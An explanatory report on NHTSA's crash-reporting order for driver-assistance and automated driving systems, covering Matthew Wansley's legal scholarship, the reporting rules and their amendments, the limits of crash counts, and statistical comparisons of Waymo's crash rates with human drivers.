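# Matthew Wansley on federal crash reports and the safety of automated driving

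## What companies must report, and Wansley's interest in it

Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies that make or run vehicles with driving automation to report certain crashes. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives in downloadable files that list crashes by company, model, month and outcome. The files do not settle whether the vehicles are safe, largely because NHTSA wrote the order to learn quickly about possible defects and does not require companies to report the miles their vehicles drove without a crash.

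Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law in New York, studies this reporting system as a form of regulation. Before joining the Cardozo faculty, he was general counsel of nuTonomy from 2016 to 2019, according to his curriculum vitae (Wansley, 2026). nuTonomy was a self-driving startup that grew out of MIT, and Delphi Automotive bought it in November 2017, according to Cardozo Law. Much of Wansley's scholarship concerns venture capital and corporate law, but two articles bear directly on the crash reports. In *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* (2024), published in the Emory Law Journal, he treats NHTSA's use of reports and recalls as an experiment and proposes ways to turn it into effective regulation. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, published in the Southern California Law Review, Wansley and Bryant Walker Smith (2026) set out the current safety rules as part of a broader discussion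 that includes fares, congestion and monopoly.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

The order covers two kinds of system and takes its definitions from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. A Level 2 driver assistance system controls steering and speed together, but a human driver must supervise it constantly. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task while in use. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system needs no human backup within the conditions its designers chose, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere.

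Those chosen conditions are the system's operational design domain. They can include a map boundary, the weather, the time of day or the type of road. Wansley and Smith write that most American ADSs work only inside bounded areas of a few warm-weather cities, and even there may stay off particular roads. A good safety record in those cities is weak evidence of how safely the systems would drive in snow.

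The possible causes of a crash differ between the two kinds of system because the human has a different job in each. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road, so the cause may lie with the driver, the system, or the way the two share the work. In its original order, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), NHTSA pointed to this "unconventional division of responsibility" and added that a driver's overreliance on the system, if the maker could have foreseen it, may itself point to a defect. A driver's inattention therefore doesn't rule out a defect in the product. A driverless ADS has no such driver, so if the vehicle caused the crash, the fault probably lies in its sensors, its software or the conditions in which the company chose to run it. But another road user may have caused the crash, for example by hitting a robotaxi stopped at a red light.

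The distinction between the two categories is less clear in practice. A prototype counts as an ADS if its maker intends it to become one, even with a safety operator on board. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" needs an attentive driver, and Wansley and Smith note that Tesla has told regulators the system is driver assistance. On its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA acknowledges that some companies put their systems in the wrong category in earlier reports, and says it is working with them to correct the errors.

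### The order, step by step

Only companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order must report crashes. These are vehicle makers, makers of the automation, and operators of ADS vehicles. Private owners and independent dealers do not have to report. NHTSA served 108 companies in 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current version of the order is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), and its service list includes Ford, BMW, parts suppliers such as Bosch, and small software firms.

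For each crash, a named company must first determine whether it happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States. A crash is any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death, so near misses do not count. The company's vehicle need not have touched anything if its braking, steering or other behavior contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's collision.

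To be reportable, a crash must also have involved a system that was engaged at some moment between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. Without this window, companies would not have to report a crash in which the system handed control back to the driver one second before impact. NHTSA justifies the 30 seconds by the time a handoff takes and by "mode confusion", in which a driver is unsure whether the car is driving itself. The current text also counts a failed attempt to switch the system on.

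The outcome of the crash then decides whether the company must report it, and how soon.

| Outcome of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, transport to a hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| None of these, but a tow truck removes a vehicle | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
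| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, where the ADS vehicle was alone or struck a vehicle or object | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle was involved and the ADS vehicle struck nothing | No report | No report |

A "vulnerable road user" is anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The serious outcomes count no matter who suffers them, so the company must report a crash even if the only injured person was in the other car.

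NHTSA explains the stricter treatment of ADS in its notice seeking to renew the order, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The agency reasons that an ADS warrants more oversight because it performs the entire driving task without a driver's involvement.

The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash, meaning information from any source, verified or not, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. NHTSA set this low threshold because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. First reports can therefore be incomplete or wrong, and a company need not report a crash it never hears about. When the company learns important new facts about a crash in the five-day class, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. Late, partial or untruthful reporting can bring civil penalties of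 up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Companies report a crash on a web form. They state which kind of system was engaged, what the vehicle was doing before the crash, what it hit, the type of road, the damage, the worst injury anyone alleges, whether air bags deployed, whether police investigated, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. The last field is a free-text narrative. NHTSA releases the answers every month as data files, after removing the exact date and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold three of the fields as confidential business information. Wansley and Smith regret that the narrative is one of them.

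### From 2021 to 2026

The first version was more demanding. Companies had one calendar day to report a serious crash with either kind of system, and they had to report every other ADS crash monthly, however small. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) followed six weeks later, moving the filing to a new website without changing the criteria. A second amendment followed in April 2023. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), prepared for the renewal, the rules before 2025 kept the one-day deadline for deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving vulnerable road users, but gave companies five days if the only trigger was a tow-away or an air bag deployment.

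The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, gave companies five days to report all of these. Companies had complained that a one-day deadline kept staff on call through weekends and holidays. NHTSA conceded that it often took several days to begin following up, and that most companies contacted it directly after a noteworthy crash anyway.

Under the same amendment, companies no longer have to report an ADS crash if it had none of the serious outcomes, the damage will probably not exceed $1,000, another vehicle was involved, and the ADS vehicle struck nothing. NHTSA had in mind crashes in which another vehicle bumps into a stationary ADS vehicle. If a robotaxi scrapes a parked car and does $200 of damage, the company must still include the crash in a monthly report. Because the monthly class now requires property damage, the wording also seems to exclude an ADS crash that damaged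 nothing but caused an injury too slight for the hospital.

The 2021 criteria, which Wansley and Smith quote, made a crash reportable if a vehicle was towed away, for both driver assistance and automated driving systems (ADS). The 2025 text keeps that criterion only for ADS. If a car under Level 2 control hits a guardrail and is towed away, but no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, its maker no longer has to report the crash. Wansley and Smith say the agency excluded some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and left most other requirements in place. That summary is fair for robotaxis, which are their subject, but it omits this change to driver assistance reporting. The criterion for vulnerable road users also narrowed, so that a vehicle must now strike such a person, whereas previously the crash only had to "involve" one.

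Other changes cut paperwork without removing any crashes from the data. Two companies with the same information about one crash no longer both report it, and a company with nothing to report in a given month doesn't file a report. Anyone comparing totals from before and after June 2025 has to account for both kinds of change.

The order came up for renewal in 2026. A federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information of this kind, and the previous approval dated from March 2023. NHTSA asked for three more years. It received fourteen comments, four of them from one person, and most supported the extension but proposed changes. NHTSA adopted none of the changes, declining to drop Level 2 systems, to add near misses or mileage, or to have outsiders verify the reports, mostly citing burden and the order's purpose. In its May 2026 notice,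 NHTSA named 106 reporting companies and estimated that they would report about 3,700 Level 2 crashes and 5,400 ADS crashes a year.

The June 2025 criteria therefore carried over unchanged. Federal actions since then have concerned other rules. NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary program for automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was working in July on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The crash reports are more likely to change through a separate rulemaking, in which NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The agency has said it will keep considering the 30-second window during that rulemaking.

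### Why the agency turned to reports and recalls

NHTSA already received early-warning reports before 2021, but they were of little use for this purpose. Manufacturers filed them quarterly, and only when someone had made a claim or alleged a defect, and the reports did not identify vehicles with an ADS or Level 2 system. The order fills that gap. When a report arrives, NHTSA's staff decide whether the crash deserves a closer look. If it does, they can demand further information, including mileage, or open a defect investigation. In the renewal notice, NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and denies that it is a program for "apples-to-apples" comparison of technologies.

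Wansley asks why a regulator that can set safety standards would rely on reports at all. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets NHTSA set performance standards, investigate, and seek recalls. For most equipment, a standard is enough. Engineers can test brakes on a track, and brakes that stop the car there will very likely stop it on the street. Wansley argues that this approach is inadequate for driving automation, because a standard can only test how the technology performs in a controlled environment. Safety depends on how the system handles edge cases, the unusual situations that its developers did not anticipate, and a regulator can hardly write a test for those. Wansley and Smith mention robotaxis that fell into a construction pit and got stuck on a flooded road. They add that a software update meant to fix one error can introduce another, so a system that passed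 a test may later get worse.

If that is right, the regulator has to monitor the vehicles on real roads and act on what it finds. NHTSA does this through crash reports and recalls. Usually it opens an investigation, exchanges data and negotiates with the company, and the company then declares a defect and changes its software, sometimes over the air. Some companies act before NHTSA does. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, initiated a recall after one of its vehicles hit a pickup truck that was hanging off a tow truck and another hit a telephone pole. A test designer might leave out a case like the towed pickup. Wansley reads NHTSA as betting that close monitoring and a credible threat of recalls will push developers to put safety first.

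The method's weakness is that the regulator learns from crashes, so the public bears the risk in the meantime. Tests could still be useful under Wansley's argument, because they could keep a system that fails in ordinary traffic off the road. NHTSA is now considering such tests. An entry in the federal rulemaking agenda, the Office of Management and Budget's *View Rule*, describes a plan to seek comment on assessing ADS "behavioral competencies" through tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Developers can prepare for a repeatable test, so Wansley's objection would apply here too if NHTSA treated a pass as proof of safety. The plan also calls for metrics to predict and track safety outcomes, which is closer to his view. His three proposals would expand the reporting and use recalls more forcefully.

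## What crash counts can and cannot show

NHTSA published the first data from the order in June 2022. By 15 May, about ten months after the first report arrived, twelve companies had reported 392 crashes of vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance, according to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022). Tesla reported 273 of them, Honda 90 and Subaru 10, and no other maker reported more than five, according to *Nearly 400 car crashes in 11 months involved automated tech*, an Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public. Twenty-five companies reported 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Waymo reported 62, the transit operator Transdev 34, and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, 23.

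The New York Times quoted Wansley in two articles that month. *How Safe Are Systems Like Tesla’s Autopilot?* (Metz, 2022), published a week before the release, discussed how hard it is to verify the industry's safety claims. *Tesla Autopilot and Other Driver-Assist Systems Linked to Hundreds of Crashes* (Boudette, Metz and Ewing, 2022) then covered the data. Cardozo School of Law's notice about Wansley's interview described the cars as "responsible for nearly 400 crashes", which overstates the data. Reports under the order do not assign blame, and the list can include a car that another driver hit from behind.

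NHTSA warned readers not to rank manufacturers by these figures, which it had not adjusted for fleet size or mileage. It does not collect that data under the order. The 392 Level 2 crashes also cannot be usefully compared with the 130 ADS crashes, because Level 2 crashes had to meet a higher reporting threshold. An ADS crash counted at the time if it caused any property damage or injury, as NHTSA explained in a companion report.

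Companies gave injury information for only 98 of the 392 Level 2 crashes, and 11 of those 98 were fatal or caused serious injury. Companies are probably more likely to hear about an injury when it is serious, so that 11% rate may not hold for all Level 2 crashes. NHTSA left another fatal crash out of the count because the type of system in the car was missing from the report.

### Why the safer maker may report more crashes

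The number of crashes a company reports depends on three things:

reported crashes = miles driven with the system on × crashes per mile × share of crashes the company learns of

Only the second factor measures safety. An invented example shows how far the other two can mislead.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100 million | 100 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 2 |
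| Actual crashes | 100 | 200 |
| Share the maker learns of | 90% | 20% |
| Reported crashes | 90 | 40 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Maker B's vehicles crash twice as often, yet B looks safer because it reports fewer than half as many crashes. Publishing the mileage would not help, because both makers drove the same distance. To recover B's true rate, an analyst would have to divide its 40 reported crashes by its 100 million miles and also by 0.2, the share of crashes B learns of, which gives 2 crashes per million miles. A company can look up its mileage, but it has no direct way to count the crashes it never heard about.

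The 2022 figures have the same problem. Tesla had about 830,000 vehicles with these systems on the road, and Honda said it had about six million. Dividing reports by vehicles gives roughly 329 per million for Tesla and 15 per million for Honda, a ratio of about 22 to 1. Part of that gap could come from differences in how many crashes each company learned of. If, hypothetically, Tesla learned of nine in ten of its crashes and Honda of one in ten, detection alone would account for a factor of nine, leaving a factor of about 2.4 for everything else, including how much owners used the systems. Nobody outside the companies could supply the real shares. NHTSA officials told the Associated Press that it was hard even to find out how many drivers used the technology.

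The formula also assumes that each report describes one real crash that met the criteria. Honda objected that its reports relied on customers' unverified statements that a system was on, and that some of those crashes might not qualify. A maker and its supplier could both report the same crash. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, later discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes in one robotaxi analysis. Those crashes were duplicates, happened off public roads or were too minor for a police report.

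### Crashes that makers don't hear about

How much a maker learns about crashes depends largely on its telematics, the equipment that sends it data from its vehicles. A car with good telematics can alert the maker to an air bag deployment almost immediately. Without good telematics, the maker may have to wait for the owner to complain and mention that the system was on. NHTSA acknowledged in 2022 that a maker with advanced telematics might report more crashes for this reason alone.

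Two fatal crashes in 2024 show how long information about a crash can take to arrive. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary vehicle at night at highway speed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, examined both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

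The first crash happened in San Antonio on 24 February. Ford learned of it on 8 March, when its staff saw a post by the driver on an owners' forum. It obtained the police report the next day and then reported the crash. The second happened in Philadelphia on 3 March. A month later, a state police officer asked an NTSB investigator about BlueCruise, and the NTSB contacted Ford, which learned of the crash on 4 April. The reporting deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash, so a report filed weeks after the crash can still be on time.

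Ford collected data from its cars, but the NTSB found that Ford had not designed its data programs to detect reportable crashes and that they did not transmit whether the air bags had deployed. The Philadelphia car's emergency-call feature placed a call, but the call included no information about whether BlueCruise was active. Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, and only two list telematics as the source. One of those concerned a test of a system still in development. In the other, according to its description, the driver told Ford about the crash.

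The NTSB found that Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes over the same period, about 85% of the total. The next two makers reported 99 and 60, and nine makers reported fewer than ten each. Level 2 technology is common in other makers' cars despite their low crash counts. In a study of makers that account for 80% of US passenger vehicles, not including Tesla, more than half of the 2023 models had Level 2 capability. The NTSB concluded that the order's database probably does not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

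Telematics explains much of Tesla's lead, but probably not all of it. Tesla listed telematics as a source for 83% of its reports. It learned of the remaining crashes, about 415, in other ways, and that is still four times as many as the next maker reported from all sources. The counts cannot show whether this is because Tesla's drivers use the systems more, its owners are more willing to complain, or its cars crash more often per mile.

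The NTSB has asked for changes to two of the three factors. In April 2026 it recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes, which would raise the share of crashes that makers learn of and make that share more even across makers. In 2017 it asked NHTSA to make companies report the miles driven with their systems on. It closed that request in 2026, rating NHTSA's response unacceptable and treating the request as superseded.

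### What a single report can leave out

A company that knows about a crash may still describe it badly. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, and fled. The Cruise vehicle braked, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian underneath it for about 20 feet.

Cruise filed its first report the next day and a required follow-up on 11 October. Neither report included what the vehicle had done after its first stop. The dragging first appeared in an update on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both earlier reports. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty. After reviewing its other filings, it added details to four reports about low-speed crashes. The settlement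 also required Cruise to tell NHTSA how many miles its vehicles drove in each zip code.

Cruise had given NHTSA video of the whole incident before it filed the first report. NHTSA said it discovered the omission by viewing video it had requested from the company (SFist, 2024). From the written report alone, the agency would have learned that another driver had set off the collision, but not that the robotaxi had then made things worse. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, treats both the crash and Cruise's mishandling of the aftermath as sources of the company's troubles.

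Omitting the dragging would have misled anyone using the narratives as NHTSA intends, to learn how robotaxis fail. It would not have changed the crash count, because the crash was one entry either way.

In *A Snapshot of Cruise Crash Reporting Transparency* (2023), Philip Koopman, who works on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, also compared federal data on Cruise's driverless crashes in July and August 2023 with reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The federal data included 39 crashes, but only eight of them appeared in the California reports. Seven of the 31 missing crashes involved an actual or possible injury, including a collision with a fire truck that seriously hurt a passenger in the robotaxi.

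Cruise may not have broken any rule. California required crash reports for vehicles operating under a testing permit, but not for those in commercial deployment. The federal entries label all of these vehicles "Remote (Commercial / Test)", so an outsider cannot tell which crash reports California should have received. Koopman wants the state to collect unredacted copies of all the federal reports.

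The federal data were more complete, covering every crash in California's data and 31 more. But California's reports include exact dates, which the public federal files omit, and street names, which Cruise claimed as confidential business information in its federal reports. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, has since described a similar problem with Waymo's reports. It also reported that California had begun rewriting its rules, with new ones due in the first half of 2026.

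Redaction remains a problem for driver assistance too. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records of deaths in such crashes.

### Finding repeated failures

The reports are still useful for the job NHTSA gave them. An analyst can notice that several vehicles have made the same mistake just by reading the reports, without the mileage data and fair idea of how many crashes are missing that are needed to claim one system is safer than another. NHTSA officials said that by the time of the 2022 release, the agency had already used the data to seek a recall and open investigations.

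In early 2026 NHTSA staff presented two tabulations of the ADS reports. Both cover the same 1,493 crashes, from July 2021 to June 2025, in which an ADS was engaged within the order's 30-second window. A team of analysts read each report's narrative and coded fields, assigned a crash type, and recorded what the ADS vehicle had been doing, who had the right of way, whether a safety driver was aboard, and whether the system was still on at impact.

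Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, found that 31% of the 1,437 light-vehicle crashes were rear-end collisions, 21% were sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction, and 20% were in a mixed group consisting mostly of backing crashes. The other vehicle struck the ADS vehicle in 97% of the rear-end crashes and 94% of those sideswipes. The ADS vehicle was stopped in about 60% of the crashes with the ADS engaged.

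These figures suggest that other drivers run into robotaxis far more often than the reverse, but they do not establish that the robotaxis drove well. Koopman's list of Cruise crashes includes one vehicle that another driver hit from behind after it braked, and one that was hit after it stopped for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The second vehicle was right to stop, while the first may have braked for no good reason, but a table of crash types puts both in the same row. The proportions also reflect the reporting rules. Until the 2025 amendment, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out, so many of the reports describe minor bumps.

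The second tabulation, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), looks more closely at particular situations. Vehicles ran into fallen debris, chains, cables and the arms of automatic gates. One drove into a chain hanging across part of a parking lot. Another picked up debris in its wheel well, which then caught fire. Passengers opened doors into passing traffic. Of the sideswipes in which another vehicle struck a driverless one, 24% happened during a passenger pickup, compared with none when a safety driver was aboard. Engineers can act on findings like these without knowing how many miles the fleet drove, for example by improving the detection of thin obstacles or warning passengers about traffic.

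Espeland states twice that the presentation offers descriptive statistics and that "no safety claims are being made". The disclaimer is needed because the yearly totals don't account for miles driven. Light-vehicle crashes rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, and reached 434 in the first half of 2025. But robotaxi companies drove more miles over the same years, so the crash rate could have fallen throughout. They also removed their safety drivers, and the share of crashes with no safety driver aboard rose from 14% to 89%.

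NHTSA can act on a small number of similar crashes. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, a developer of automated driving systems, after identifying 16 crashes in Texas, according to The Machine Record. Avride's vehicles had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped or slow-moving ones, and hit objects partly blocking the lane. All had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and only one crash caused an injury, which was minor. Avride answered that its incidents per mile had steadily declined. A falling rate would be good news, but it wouldn't explain why the software kept making the same kind of mistake. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update software that could change lanes without yielding.

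NHTSA opened its investigation of comma.ai, whose openpilot software provides driver assistance, after even fewer crashes. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 others.

A large enough fleet will repeat almost any kind of crash by chance, so a repeated failure does not prove a defect. It does give NHTSA reason to demand the mileage and vehicle data needed to determine whether there is one. The greater danger is missing a real pattern. The two BlueCruise crashes happened eight days apart, and both cars were traveling above 70 mph. Ford had designed the system's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, to avoid braking for false alarms. Prompt reports of both crashes would have brought that design choice to NHTSA's attention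 in early March, but Ford did not know about the second crash until April.

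## What comparisons with human drivers show

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires crashes per mile for both. Data on robotaxi crashes come from the order, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies do not publish theirs, which according to IIHS makes it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash. The best evidence therefore concerns Waymo. Two research groups using different methods have found that its vehicles crash far less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The evidence on deaths is much more limited, and comparisons of driver assistance systems are even weaker.

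### Turning reports into rates

Dividing Waymo's crashes by its miles is easy. It is harder to find a human benchmark that counts the same thing.

Crash rates vary between cities and between parts of a city, so researchers use human crash and mileage data from the areas where Waymo operates. They also leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little without a human driver. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would lower the human crash rate.

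Severity matters because companies must report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. If a researcher compared every Waymo report with police-reported human crashes, Waymo would look much worse than it is. Police records also miss some serious human crashes, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported. Correcting for this raises the human crash rate, which makes Waymo look better by comparison.

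Comparisons can also mislead when they confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company's rate is like the second figure, because it counts every crash that one of its vehicles was in. Waymo's safety data page gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An analyst who used 1.9 as the benchmark would make robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are compared with human drivers.

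### Waymo's study and the Insurance Institute's

Waymo's main peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from its reports under the order and compared them with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties. They used outcomes that police records also contain, such as injuries and air bag deployments. They weighted the human benchmark toward the neighborhoods where Waymo drove most and corrected its injury rate for unreported crashes.

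According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the benchmark, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo cautioned that the serious-injury result was statistically significant but based on a small number of events.

The company has since updated the comparison using the same methods. By June 2026 its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

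| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. The count of three could be slightly low, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm a serious injury and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

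Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 88 in rear-end collisions, compared with 169. A careful driver can avoid a car running a red light more easily than one coming from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them.

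*Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) at IIHS, assessed severity differently. The researchers read the narratives in all companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the vehicle had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of 736 crashes.

Sixty-four of the 159 crashes involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same metropolitan areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

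Deciding which crashes belong in the count is subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo. They also checked their judgments against the reports' information on police involvement. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers coded as reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest.

Some groups in the study had too few crashes to interpret. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes, and its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three. Waymo's later data on cyclists are more informative because they show nine injury crashes, compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark.

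### How much depends on the benchmark

The table below compares the two groups' injury rates for human drivers, per million miles, in each city. The second column gives the rates from Teoh and colleagues, and the third gives those rates divided by 0.68 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported.

| Area | Human injury crashes | Corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
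|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 |

The benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as the IIHS's. Much of the gap probably arises because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weights its benchmark toward the streets its vehicles use. The wider area is a poor match for driving in the dense city, so the IIHS figure probably makes human drivers in the city look safer than they are.

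Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is below all three benchmarks, though the size of its advantage depends on which one is used. The rate, 0.67 per million miles, is 90% below Waymo's own benchmark, 64% below the corrected IIHS figure and 48% below the uncorrected one. Across all cities, removing the correction for unreported crashes would reduce Waymo's injury advantage from 82% to about 74%.

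Empty vehicles also lower Waymo's injury count, because a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS count were empty. However, Waymo says its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and its advantage on air bag crashes is just as large. Waymo also did not correct the air bag benchmark for unreported crashes, so this comparison avoids two of the main objections to the injury figures.

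Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, many of them in old cars. Teoh and colleagues accept that the benchmark measures how people actually drive, not how well they could. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses the age of the cars. It found that over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury insurance claims than human drivers of recent models. Nobody has a good mileage figure for sober, attentive drivers, so a similar comparison with them isn't yet possible.

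In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared robotaxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had 14 crashes in just under a million driverless miles, or 14.1 per million miles, compared with 15.5 for Uber in 2020. With only 14 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is about 8 to 24 per million miles, so the two rates are statistically indistinguishable.

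Chen and Shladover warned that the reporting rules made Waymo look worse, because it had to report even trivial crashes and Uber drivers may not have reported all of theirs. On the other hand, driverless vehicles then ran mostly at night, when traffic was lighter. The Uber rate may also be too high because the mileage included only trips that began and ended in the city, while the crashes included any that happened there.

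Cruise did much worse in the same study, with 59 crashes per million miles in its pilot service and 64 in its paid service. Yet Cruise had advertised 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The two comparisons covered different parts of Cruise's driving and used different benchmarks. Cruise's benchmark for human drivers was one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million, which is four times the Uber rate that Chen and Shladover used.

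### What Wansley and Smith conclude

In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Wansley and Smith say that Waymo reports its own data and that the human baselines can be disputed, but they do not doubt the direction of the results for routine driving. They also find the comparison with Uber encouraging, because the law required robotaxi crashes to be reported, while many human drivers' crashes go unreported.

Their caution about self-reporting applies to the IIHS study too, since it used Waymo's crash reports and mileage. But Waymo's injury rate would reach its benchmark only if the company had left out more than four in five of its injury crashes or overstated its mileage more than fivefold. Leaving out that many crashes would be hard to hide and would expose the company to NHTSA's penalties.

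The words "routine driving" matter because an average over millions of ordinary miles can be excellent while the software still mishandles edge cases. The average also combines many software versions, so it would be slow to reveal a bad update. The result applies only to Waymo, as Cruise's record shows.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

Wansley and Smith say it is too early to draw conclusions about fatal crashes. They put the American rate at about 1.33 fatal collisions per 100 million miles and Waymo's mileage at about 200 million. At that rate, human drivers would have about 2.7 fatal crashes over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 7% chance of having none, so even a record without fatal crashes would not quite have been enough to conclude that Waymo's rate is lower than that of human drivers.

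However, NHTSA's 2022 figure of 1.33 is a rate of deaths, not fatal crashes, and it covers the whole country, including freeways. A better match for Waymo's record is the rate at which vehicles are involved in fatal crashes on the kinds of road Waymo uses. In the IIHS data, that rate is 2.2 per 100 million miles, based on 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles.

Waymo's record includes deaths. On 19 January 2025 in San Francisco, a human driver traveling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light, killing someone in one of them. That car bumped an empty Waymo, according to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller 2026). In September 2025 in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and fled, Boing Boing (2025) reported. As far as the reports show, Waymo caused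 neither crash. A fair comparison still has to count both, because the rate for human drivers also includes crashes involving drivers who did nothing wrong.

These appear to be the only two fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The table shows the probability that a fleet with the human rate would have so few by chance.

| Human rate used | Per 100 million miles | Expected over Waymo's miles | Chance of two or fewer |
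|---|---|---|---|
| People killed, national | 1.33 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, Waymo's areas, no freeways | 2.2 | 6.0 | 6% |

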